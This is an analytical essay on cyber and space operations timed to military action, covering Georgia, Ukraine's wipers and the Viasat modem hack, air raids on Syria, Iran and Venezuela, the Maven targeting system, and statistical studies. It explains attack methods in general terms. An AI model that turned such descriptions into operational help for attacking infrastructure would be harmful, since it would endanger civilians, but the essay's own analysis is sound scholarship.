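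More floods of traffic hit government and bank websites on the afternoon of 23 February. Shortly before 5 p.m. in Kyiv, about 12 hours before the first missiles, the security firm ESET detected another wiper on hundreds of Ukrainian computers. ESET called it HermeticWiper and Microsoft called it FoxBlade. It used a component of a legitimate disk-management program to write directly to the disk and destroy the data that a computer needs to start up and find its files.

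HermeticWiper carried a creation date of 28 December 2021. Such dates are easy to forge, but Symantec, another security firm, found that attackers had been inside one victim's network since 23 December, so preparations had begun at least two months before the invasion. At one organisation, the attackers took over the central server that sends settings to every computer and used it to distribute the wiper. ESET initially counted victims in at least five organisations and Microsoft later counted more than a dozen, but the number of affected computers stayed in the hundreds.

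### The Viasat hack

KA-SAT is a communications satellite that provides internet access across Europe. The American company Viasat owned it in 2022, and Ukraine's armed forces and police were among its customers. The attackers targeted the ground network that managed customers' modems and did not touch the satellite itself.

According to the account Viasat published on 30 March 2022, the attackers exploited a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to an internal network from outside. This gave them access to the part of the network that Viasat's contractor used for management. From there they moved to the section that controlled the modems and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Without this data, a modem could not rejoin the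 network.

Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne found a program that could have done the overwriting, which they named AcidRain, and Viasat said their finding was consistent with its own. Both accounts can be true if the attackers used the management system to deliver and run AcidRain. Like the Volt Typhoon intruders in American networks, they relied on tools that were already part of the network, and the modems carried out the commands because they came from the system that normally managed them.

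The attackers also used other modems in Ukraine to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for working modems to stay connected. A Viasat executive later said that between 40,000 and 45,000 modems were disabled, most of them in about 45 minutes. Only several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine. The rest were elsewhere in Europe, including in Germany, where the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity automatically. The modems were not physically ruined, but each one needed a technician's visit or a replacement. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems.

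The European Union, which blamed Russia in May 2022, said the attack took place an hour before the invasion. Viasat's own timeline suggests a shorter gap, with the first hostile traffic at 3:02 a.m. UTC, or 5:02 a.m. in Kyiv. Vladimir Putin had announced the operation on television a few minutes earlier, and people in Kyiv began hearing the first missiles explode at about the time the attack started. Some Russian columns from Belarus crossed the border nearly two hours later. Such close timing is strong evidence that the attack was coordinated with the military plan, much stronger than any evidence from Georgia.

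### Two readings of its military value

The best-known assessment of the Viasat hack came from Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-security official, who told reporters in March 2022 that it had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". (Zhora was talking about the satellite outage, although the Modern War Institute article applies his remark to the wiper attack of 23 February.) Many analysts took his statement as proof that a cyber attack had seriously hampered an army on the first day of an invasion.

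Zhora corrected this impression in a September 2022 interview with the journalist Kim Zetter. He said that Ukraine's forces relied mainly on land lines and used satellite modems as a backup, so losing the modems hadn't seriously harmed military communications.

The hack's target and timing are reasons to think it mattered. The attackers disabled a network that the Ukrainian military used, just when commanders most needed to talk. Backups also matter most on the first day of a war, when missiles may cut the main lines. Some units may have had no other good connection, and Ukraine would have had no reason to announce that during the fighting.

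Those who think the attack on satellite modems mattered little can point out that Ukrainian headquarters kept giving orders and the defenders of Kyiv stopped the Russian advance. No public account of the first days describes Ukraine losing a battle, or a unit failing to move, because of a dead satellite modem. Jon Bateman, who studied Russia's wartime cyber operations, concluded only that they may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion.

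Zhora spoke for Ukraine, which had reason to stress its losses in March, when it was asking for help, and its resilience by September. His September correction is more convincing because it explains how the army communicated without the modems and is consistent with the course of the fighting. The hack succeeded technically, but its military benefit was probably small. Jamming around Kyiv seems to have helped Russian forces more during those days.

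### Why the effects in Ukraine stayed limited

Only events before the invasion can explain why the opening cyber attacks achieved so little, but explanations of Ukraine's resilience often mix them with later events.

Ukraine already had hundreds of internet providers and many separate cable routes, so no single company's failure could take the country offline. After years of attacks, government bodies and power companies had also learned to keep copies of their data and to work by hand when computers failed.

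A team from US Cyber Command had also arrived in December 2021 to search Ukrainian networks for intruders. According to the Financial Times, American specialists found and removed a wiper from the state railway's computers. Around a million people escaped by train in the first days of the war, so the wiper could have done great harm. The newspaper also reported that similar software went undetected in the border police's systems, and that computer failures there added to the chaos at a crossing into Romania. When HermeticWiper appeared, Microsoft updated its antivirus software within three hours to recognise it.

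The move to foreign clouds came mostly after the invasion began, so it can't explain the weak results of the cyber attacks on 23 and 24 February. Ukrainian law had restricted storing government data in commercial clouds until parliament changed it on 17 February, a week before the invasion. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and officials used them to copy land registers, tax records and other data. PrivatBank, one of the banks that attackers had flooded with traffic in February, moved its systems abroad in less than 45 days. These measures protected Ukraine against later missiles as well as hackers, and an early Russian strike did hit a government data centre.

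Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became very important to Ukraine's army only in the months after the opening of the invasion. Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for help on 26 February, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Russian attempts to hack and jam them had limited success. But Starlink also made Ukraine dependent on a foreign company whose owner could refuse service, much as Georgia had depended on the goodwill of a web host in Atlanta.

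Part of the explanation is that Russia told many of its own units about the invasion very late. Hackers can help an advancing brigade only if they know where it is going and which network its opponents use. The dates of HermeticWiper and the timing of the Viasat hack show that at least some of Russia's hackers received orders in time. But there is little sign of detailed joint planning to link particular intrusions to particular ground attacks. The people who could have done this planning may have known too little, although this is an inference from the results.

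Russia also expected to take over Ukraine within days, so it had reason to leave the country's telephone networks and power stations intact, and its own troops used Ukrainian mobile networks. When Russia did want to destroy something, a missile was often simpler than a cyber attack. Chincharadze notes that missile strikes disrupted Ukraine's internet more severely than the Viasat hack did.

It is hard to tell how much the defence limited the damage and how much poor Russian planning did. In the railway case, defenders stopped at least one attack that could have mattered. But HermeticWiper damaged only hundreds of computers in a country with millions, and I doubt defenders blocked it almost everywhere else. The attackers probably had access to fairly few networks when the order came.

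### The two wars compared

| | Georgia, 2008 | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Public websites of the government, news media and banks | Websites, then computers inside ministries and companies, then a satellite network used by the army |
| Skill required | Low for most participants, who used ready-made tools | High for the wipers and the Viasat hack, low for the floods |
| Lead time | First attack 20 days before the invasion, with some material prepared two years earlier | First destructive attack 42 days before the invasion, with hidden access from December 2021 at the latest |
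| Direct effect | 54 websites defaced or blocked, some of them for days | Hundreds of computers wiped on 23 February and more than 40,000 modems disabled, most of them outside Ukraine |
| Effect on the fighting | None that Georgian officials noticed | Disputed, but probably small |

Between the two wars, the attackers' skill improved much more than their military results did, partly because the defenders improved too. Georgia had no national plan for such an attack and improvised one over a weekend. Ukraine had spent eight years learning from Russian attacks, and large technology companies were already watching its networks.

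Russia also failed to isolate the Ukrainian government from the public, which it had partly managed in Georgia. In 2008, a flood of traffic to a few dozen websites shut down many of the official channels the Georgian government used to publish news. On the second evening of the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky recorded a phone video on a Kyiv street to show that he had not fled. The video spread over social networks whose servers were mostly abroad, so an attacker would have had to cut off most of the country's connections to stop it.

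Longer preparation in Ukraine gave the attackers hidden access, which let them do more damage than flooding websites with traffic would have, but using some of that access in January 2022 exposed their methods. After the WhisperGate attack that month, Microsoft set up a secure line to Ukrainian cyber-security officials, and it was in place when HermeticWiper appeared in February. The attackers in Georgia also revealed themselves early, when they attacked the president's website in July 2008. Georgia made little use of the 20 days that followed, and its websites were still on the same vulnerable servers when the war began.

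## Cyber and space operations timed to air strikes, from Syria 2007 to Iran 2026

Russia's hackers in 2022 were supporting an invasion that needed Ukraine's army and government to stay confused for days. An air raid needs far less, because the attacker chooses the moment and has to disrupt only particular radars and radios.

A radar with a range of 250 kilometres gives about 17 minutes' warning of a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour, so blinding it for half an hour may be enough. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each hour of finding and undoing an intrusion. The chance that its effect lasts t hours is then 0.9^t, which is about 97% for 20 minutes but only 0.05% for three days. If hackers have an 80% chance of disabling any one network, their chance of disabling ten at once is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. These rates are invented, and real failures are seldom independent, but they show why the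 same skill can be much more useful for a raid than for an invasion, which needs more networks disabled for longer.

An attacker can also study a few radars more thoroughly than a whole country's computers, because air-defence systems come from a handful of exporters and stay in service for decades. But RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary on the American raid in Venezuela, notes that bombing infrastructure is more certain to work than hacking it. Hackers are therefore useful mainly for helping the first aircraft get close enough to bomb.

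### Syria, 2007

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency later judged that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel said nothing official until 2018, when its military released a short account saying that eight fighters had flown there and back in about four hours. Syria shot none of them down, although it had many Russian-made radars and missiles.

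In autumn 2007, Aviation Week reported that Israel had attacked a radar site near the Turkish border with bombs and electronic signals, and that Syria's radar network had then stopped working for the length of the raid. The magazine suggested that Israel had used something like Suter, an American system for entering air-defence networks by radio. It described Suter as transmitting data that the network's computers accept as genuine, rather than noise as a jammer does, which lets the intruder see what the radar crews see, add false targets or point sensors the wrong way.

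This is possible in principle, because a radar's antenna feeds a computer. In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake wrote that someone might instead have planted a hidden flaw in the radar software before Syria received it, or that an agent might have tapped a fibre-optic cable inside the country. The variety of explanations suggests that they were guesses.

Syria announced the same day that its air defences had fired at Israeli aircraft. If that is true, at least some crews detected something, although a government that had just failed to stop a raid had reason to claim this even if it was false. Bombing one radar, jamming others and choosing a route along the border could explain the failure without any hacking. Israel has never confirmed that it hacked Syria's air defences, and the raid is weak evidence of what hacking can do. The raid did not start a war, since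 Syria did not retaliate.

### Iran's nuclear sites, 2025

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, nine days into a war that Israel had begun partly with drones hidden inside Iran. Seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped the heaviest bombs. Cyber Command disrupted Iranian missile defences to support the bombers, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* adds that electronic-warfare units of the US Space Force helped protect them. Those units are known to have a small deployable jammer called the Remote Modular Terminal, but officials have declined to name the systems used in the strikes.

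General Caine said after the strike that Iran's surface-to-air missile crews appeared not to have seen the bombers. Hacking may have contributed, but Israel had been bombing Iranian air defences for nine days, the B-2 is built to be hard to detect, and American fighters flew ahead of it. The United States had also sent other bombers west over the Pacific as decoys.

The cyber operation could have been worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the already low risk of losing a B-2. The United States has only 19 of them, and losing one over Iran would have been a military and political disaster.

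### Caracas, 3 January 2026

About 150 aircraft took part in the raid that captured President Maduro. Caine said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to "create a pathway" for the force. President Trump credited American expertise with turning off the lights. Three weeks later, he told the New York Post about a secret weapon he called "The Discombobulator".

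Unnamed officials told the New York Times that American hackers had turned off the power in Caracas and restored it within minutes, and that cyber attacks had interfered with air-defence radar. But according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, which relays their account, some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces captured Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours.

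CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes photographs and videos of serious damage at at least three substations, including large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. One is at Fuerte Tiuna, a military base in Caracas. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles. Grid and military specialists who reviewed the images agreed that the damage could have caused the outages even without a cyber attack. Patrick Miller, who runs a security firm for the electricity industry, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyber attack.

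The length of the outages is weak evidence of their cause. A transformer full of bullet holes takes more than five minutes to repair, so the long outages near the base probably came from physical damage. The short ones don't prove a hack, because when a damaged line short-circuits, protective switches can disconnect healthy lines around it, and operators can restore those quickly. The size of the blackout is also in doubt. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that her team had seen no widespread blackout, and that the areas that lost power lost it for a couple of hours. Logs from the grid's control system could show whether switches opened on command before the shooting started, but none are public.

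Venezuela's grid was also in poor condition. One hydroelectric dam supplied 70–80% of the country's electricity, and in 2019 a blackout hit at least 18 states. Maduro blamed an American cyber attack, while most experts thought the cause was a fire on the transmission lines from the dam. RUSI points out that a decayed grid is easier to break into but fails unpredictably, which makes the effects of an attack harder to control. This is a reason to doubt that hackers could have switched most of a city off and on again so neatly, although it doesn't rule that out.

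The radar claims are even harder to check. No outsider knows how many of Venezuela's Russian and Chinese air-defence systems were working before the raid. American Growler aircraft, which carry powerful jammers, took part, so a radar could have failed because of jamming, hacking, bombing or years without spare parts. Some Venezuelan forces could still shoot back, and they hit one American helicopter, which stayed in the air.

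Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that the Americans might have used cyber attacks first, so that more missiles got through, and then used missiles to keep the power off. That sequence makes military sense and fits the public evidence well, but only slightly better than a plan with no hacking of the grid. It is more likely that American hackers were in Venezuelan networks beforehand to gather intelligence, which RUSI considers almost certain.

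A cyber attack had also taken down the website of Venezuela's state oil company in December, a week after US forces seized one of its tankers, and reportedly held up cargoes. The company blamed the United States, but no independent researcher has confirmed this. The attack might have been preparation for the raid or a separate attempt to hurt oil exports.

### The start of the Iran war

The attack on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. in Tehran on 28 February 2026, which was 1:15 a.m. Eastern Standard Time (6:15 UTC). U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the time as 1:15 a.m. without a time zone, which makes the attack look like a night raid. In the Pentagon's transcript of his briefing on 2 March, Caine first gives the correct Eastern Standard and Tehran times, but later says "Eastern Daylight Time". American clocks did not go forward until 8 March, so daylight time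 would put the attack an hour too early, at 8:45 a.m. in Tehran.

The attack came in daylight because its first target was Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to RUSI, the CIA had told Israel where he would be, and the United States and Israel changed the timing of the whole operation to catch him there. Israel already had access to security and traffic cameras in Iran. The war therefore opened with something like a raid, in which disrupting a few phone towers near one compound could matter more than disrupting a national network. Any cyber attack also had to be ready at short notice, since nobody could have known the date and hour months ahead.

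Caine claimed a much broader effect, saying that space and cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively". But in the same briefing, 57 hours into the war, he said that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles, which doesn't fit a literal reading of his claim. Iran's response may have been slower or less organised than it would otherwise have been, but it was still large.

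Descriptions of the space operations are vaguer. An article from US Space Command's own magazine, reprinted in Diálogo Américas (2026), said forces orbiting hundreds of miles above the Earth had struck the first blows. It is more likely that jammers on the ground interfered with Iranian satellite links. Charles Galbreath, a space specialist at the Mitchell Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he suspected Iran was using satellite communications and that the Americans would have wanted to block them. He based this on what such units usually do and had no inside account of the day.

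### The prayer app and the blackout

Just after the first bombs fell, users of BadeSaba, an Iranian app that gives prayer times, received a notification saying "help has arrived". Later messages promised forgiveness to those who changed sides. The app has more than 5 million downloads, but nobody has published how many people saw the messages or acted on them. Some reports attribute the hack to Israel, but CSIS says no official has confirmed this. Hackers also put anti-government text on the front page of the state news agency IRNA.

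Iran then lost almost all internet connectivity. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, measured it at 54% of normal in parts of the country and soon afterwards at 4% nationally, as bne IntelliNews' *Iran plunges into near-total internet blackout as US-Israeli strikes continue* (2026) reported that day. The measurements point mostly to the Iranian government as the cause, rather than to the disruption of communications that Caine claimed.

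Filter.Watch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) combines data from several monitors, which show that the public internet was still working when the first bombs landed. Traffic collapsed at about 10:30 a.m. in Tehran, 45 minutes after the attack began, and fell to nearly zero on the three main networks at about 3:30 p.m. In the hour before the first collapse, web traffic had risen, presumably because people were looking for news.

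Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can deliver data to. If someone bombs the equipment or wipes the computers that run it, those announcements usually disappear along with the traffic. In Iran, only about 3% of the country's addresses dropped out of the announcements. The equipment was therefore running and connected, but something was blocking the data. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, drew the same conclusion from its own records.

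The evidence suggests that Iran's own authorities imposed the block, though a foreign hacker who had taken over the country's filtering system could in theory produce this pattern. Iran's domestic network kept running, state media published a list of the sites people could still use, and approved users kept their access to the outside world. Iranians who tried to get round the block received text messages, apparently from the police, threatening to cut off their phones. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also lists earlier shutdowns by the authorities, including one in June 2025 and another in January 2026. The block lasted almost three months, until partial service returned on 26 May.

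American or Israeli attacks may have caused some of the damage. Further outages on 1 March affected several unrelated networks at once, which suggested broken cables or lost power. Caine may also have been talking about military networks that outside monitors cannot see. But the 4% figure does not measure what Cyber Command achieved, because Iran's government cut off its own public. It did so partly to control the news and partly, in Williams's view, to make foreign intrusions and propaganda less effective. The shutdown probably also stopped most people from receiving any more messages through the prayer app.

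### Maven and the first 1,000 targets

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and a person checks them. The software then uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or weapons that could hit a target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

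Maven mainly saves staff time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says the scale of the first day in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it reached that figure.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command had compiled a list of fixed Iranian sites over decades, and that the AI was mainly designed for unknown or moving targets. Software therefore did not find the opening day's 1,000 targets in a day. The pace of the campaign supports this. Central Command counted about 6,000 targets after 13 days, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 after a month. After the first day, the average was a little over 400 a day, less than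 half the opening rate. An attacker using up a prepared list would slow down in this way, although the supply of missiles and aircraft must have mattered too.

Maven's language model at the time was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of what it did differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps users work with the other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude did not create targets itself but helped identify points of interest. But The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An earlier Decoder article, based on a Washington Post report, said that Maven as a whole had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets.

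Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating Maven and Claude as the same thing. Maven's image recognition and its tools for matching weapons to targets are older than its language model. The assurance that the model "does not create targets" is narrow, because summarising documents about a site and answering questions about it could influence which sites a planner picks. Outsiders cannot tell how much Claude mattered, because nobody has published logs of what planners asked it.

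The Pentagon also had a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, while Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch to another on its classified networks.

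Hitting targets faster did not settle the war. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

### The school in Minab

Sometime between 11:16 and 11:30 that morning, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as teachers were trying to send the children home. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

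A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was at fault and may have used outdated targeting data, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's software was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets.

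The dispute is about why nobody caught the mistake later. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and reviewed the target list, and thought software that compares old and new satellite images could have spotted the change. Sources who spoke to CNN, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), say officials ignored the targeting platform's alerts about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". Another American report, relayed in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), blames excessive trust in Maven. Some Central Command staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

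Most of this can be true at once. The record was wrong long before Maven used it, so AI did not create the original error. But officials who ignored alerts made a different mistake from staff who waited for alerts that never came, and each mistake would need a different remedy. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. A recommendation based on a bad record would still be the software's output, even if a person approved it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

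Defense One argues that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could check them. Speed is a danger, but it doesn't excuse this case. Reviewers normally look at a fixed target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a careful check takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours requires about 21 analysts on duty at all times. The US military could have staffed that several times over. Commanders decided how much checking to do before the strikes, even with technology that made it possible to hit 1,000 targets in a day.

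### What other states can learn from the claims

| Operation | Claims by officials or their sources | What outsiders could observe | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | Israel admitted the raid in 2018 but no hacking | A destroyed building, and Israeli fuel tanks that fell in Turkey | Whether anyone deceived the radars, and how |
| Iran, June 2025 | Cyber and jamming units helped the bombers | Damage at the nuclear sites | Which systems failed, and for how long |
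| Venezuela, January 2026 | Hackers cut the power and interfered with radar | Damaged substations and uneven outages | Whether the hack came first, or happened at all |
| Iran, February 2026 | Cyber and space forces blinded Iran | Filtered internet traffic, a hacked app and heavy Iranian retaliation | Effects on military networks |

Governments used to say much less about their cyber operations. The United States created Cyber Command in 2010 but first acknowledged an offensive cyber operation only in 2016, against the Islamic State group. Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reads Caine's remarks as a sign that American leaders now treat cyber attacks as a normal part of large operations rather than a separate, covert matter.

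Talking this way carries little risk as long as the claims stay vague. Caine named no system and described no technique, so he gave Iran's engineers little help in finding the intruders. Other governments may still spend time and money searching their radar networks for American hackers, whether or not any are there. They also have more reason to treat an intrusion as the first step of an air strike, even if the intruder is only spying.

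The claims may also mislead governments. One that believes hackers cut the power in Caracas might protect its software but leave its transformers behind a wire fence. It might also expect too much from its own hackers. All three American operations were against countries with weak or already damaged air defences, and China's or Russia's would be much harder to overcome.

Israeli leaders hoped that staying silent about the 2007 raid would let Syria's President Bashar al-Assad play it down and reduce the pressure on him to retaliate. Syria complained but did not strike back. Silence could not have hidden the 2026 attack on Iran, but a government that wants to keep a single raid from escalating may do better to say nothing about how its forces got in.

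## How often wars open this way, and how much it helps

The openings in Georgia, Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran drew attention partly because they involved hacking. Finding out how common such openings are requires comparing a list of military disputes with a list of cyber attacks.

### Rival states from 2000 to 2010

*Fighting in Cyberspace* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2024) compares cyber attacks with military confrontations. The cyber attacks come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which lists known attacks between pairs of rival states. The confrontations come from a dataset of "militarized interstate disputes", which include threats and shows of force as well as combat.

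Hacking and military disputes should tend to happen together if states use cyber attacks to help their armed forces, but more of one should mean less of the other if states use cyber attacks as a substitute for force. The statistical method distinguished between hacking and force used at the same time and those used in sequence, so it could also detect hacking that regularly came before a clash.

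In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke argued that online conflict was much more likely to accompany force than to replace it. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) reported neither pattern. It found that from 2000 to 2010 rivals mostly used cyber and military operations independently, with a few exceptions such as Georgia.

Kostyuk and Gartzke give two reasons. First, coordination is hard. Hackers need a long time to find a way into a particular network and have to start again once they have used that access, while a gun crew can keep firing as long as it has shells. Second, states use hacking and military force for different purposes. Hacking is good for stealing secrets and influencing opinion, but a state that wants territory or a new government next door has to send soldiers.

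They did find an indirect link. As a country's internet access grows, it gets into more cyber conflicts and fewer conventional ones. They attribute this to the rising value of information compared with land, but other causes are hard to rule out, since well-connected countries are also richer and differ in many other ways.

The study is good evidence against the idea that hacking routinely accompanies military disputes. It is much weaker evidence about how wars open, because most of the disputes never became wars and states started few wars against each other in those 11 years. Known cyber attacks were also scarce. An early version of the cyber dataset, covering 2001 to 2011, has only 110 incidents, and only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had any cyber conflict. The data also end before most of the destructive attacks that people now worry about. Kostyuk and Gartzke themselves expected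 closer coordination if armies got better at it.

### Later counts

CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* uses a newer version of the dataset, which runs to 2020 and contains 28 Russian cyber incidents against Ukraine. Only 11% of them targeted the military, and none caused lasting physical damage. CSIS counted 47 more incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022, using reports from Microsoft and the Ukrainian government. It found that incidents became more frequent around the invasion but less severe on average.

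The number of incidents did rise, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the two lists come from different sources. The fall in average severity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft and several governments were by then watching Ukrainian networks closely. They would have recorded many small incidents that nobody would have noticed in 2012, which alone would lower the average.

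Studies of when cyber attacks happen within wars mostly support the idea that hackers and soldiers work separately. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) found that in the earlier phase of the war in Ukraine, hackers on both sides had trouble responding to battlefield events, let alone influencing them. In Syria, too, the timing of cyber attacks was unrelated to the fighting.

Microsoft argued that hacking and fighting in Ukraine overlapped geographically in the first weeks after the 2022 invasion. According to Bateman, levels of hacking and fighting were both high or both low in 15 of Ukraine's regions and did not match in the other nine. If each region had an even chance of matching, 15 or more of the 24 would match about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence of coordination. The regions also average more than 9,000 square miles, too large an area to link a hack to a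 particular battle.

Using data on internet outages in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023, Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Interdependence* that the two sides were more likely to disrupt the internet during mobile offensives. When the front was static, they had more reason to leave it running for coordination, intelligence and deception. Outages can come from shelling and power cuts as well as hacking, so this is evidence about when armies want to cut communications by any means. It suggests that an attacker gains most from cutting them at the start of an invasion, when troops are moving fast.

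### A stockpile that ran out

Any help that Russian cyber attacks gave the initial invasion of Ukraine was modest, and Bateman found that their number, impact and novelty fell steeply within weeks. Microsoft found that destructive attacks hit 22 organisations in the first week of the war, about three a week for the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. It saw almost none in August and September and a small rise in October. The security firm Mandiant, which counted attacks rather than victims, found five in the first week and fewer than one a week on average afterwards. Russia used four new kinds of destructive software in the first week, but Microsoft found no new ones between early April and late June.

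The likely reason is that Russia used up its tools and access faster than it could replace them. Each wiper attack alerts the victim and gives security firms a sample that they can program their products to detect. The hackers then need a new way in and often new software.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of the stockpile. Destructive attacks hit about 22 + 5 × 3 = 37 organisations in the first six weeks. If the hackers could prepare only about one new attack a week, the later rate, then six of the 37 were prepared during those weeks and the other 31 relied on access gained before the war. At that rate, Russia would have needed about seven months without any attacks to rebuild its stockpile. The estimate ignores improvements in Ukraine's defences and other demands on the hackers' time, but it shows how a strong first week can depend on long preparation that attackers can't repeat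 during a war.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists rapid regeneration among 48 traits that other scholars have proposed for cyber conflict. Russia's experience is evidence against that trait, at least for attacks meant to destroy data inside a closely monitored country.

Bateman's timeline also weakens the popular explanation that the Kremlin told its hackers about the invasion too late. If late notice had been the main problem, the attacks should have increased as the hackers caught up, but they peaked at the start. He gives more weight to the small size of Russia's cyber forces, how slowly they replaced their tools, and Ukraine's defences. He also thinks there were so many causes that removing one or two would have changed little.

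The scale of the war made the decline matter more. In the first four months, Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and only about 50 destructive cyber attacks. Bateman suggests that armed forces without much larger cyber units might attack in short bursts, each followed by months of rebuilding. They would have to time each burst to match a physical attack. Two years into the war, *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (Wilde, 2024) still found Russia's disruptive operations less decisive than people had feared.

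### The officials who disagree

In an April 2022 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar*, David Cattler and Daniel Black, both NATO intelligence officials at the time, argued that cyber operations had been "Russia's biggest military success to date" in Ukraine. They estimated that Russia had used more destructive software on 24 February alone than all other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. Jeremy Fleming, then head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called it a fallacy that cyber had not been a factor. Matt Olsen, a senior US Justice Department official, spoke of a "hot cyber war".

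Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Bateman notes that sceptics often ask whether hackers paralysed Ukraine's government and infrastructure, which is a very demanding standard. Those who think cyber attacks mattered point to the number of attacks and to signs that Russia coordinated them with its armed forces, even when the results were trivial. Cattler and Black also wrote that no single domain of operations decides a war, which few sceptics would dispute.

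But their claim about Russia's "biggest military success" is hard to defend. By April, Russian troops had captured Kherson, a regional capital, and no cyber attack had achieved anything comparable.

Officials may know of successes that they cannot publish. In November 2022, The Economist reported that American, European and Ukrainian officials all said many cyber attacks had been synchronised with physical ones. Bateman could find very few examples in public sources. The best example after the opening day was in Dnipro, where a wiper hit a government agency on 11 March, the day of the first major air strikes on the city. He argues that even if the wiper slowed the emergency services, it gained Russia almost nothing, because the ground attack that the strikes were probably meant to prepare for never came.

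### Cyber attacks without war, and wars without cyber attacks

After Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn in 2007, attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with traffic for about three weeks, but Russia did not invade. Hackers cut electricity to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016, when part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. Russia was already fighting Ukraine in the east through local forces and some of its own troops, but did not launch a full invasion for another five years.

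The NotPetya attack of 2017 disrupted hundreds of Ukrainian organisations and caused about $10 billion in losses worldwide, far more than the wiper malware that accompanied the 2022 invasion, but no new war followed. The size of a cyber attack is therefore a poor guide to whether an invasion is coming. An attacker can wait until its tools are ready unless it has to strike in time for an invasion, in which case it must use whatever access it has.

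States have also used cyber attacks to avoid a war. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. Kostyuk and Gartzke treat it as a substitute for Israeli air strikes.

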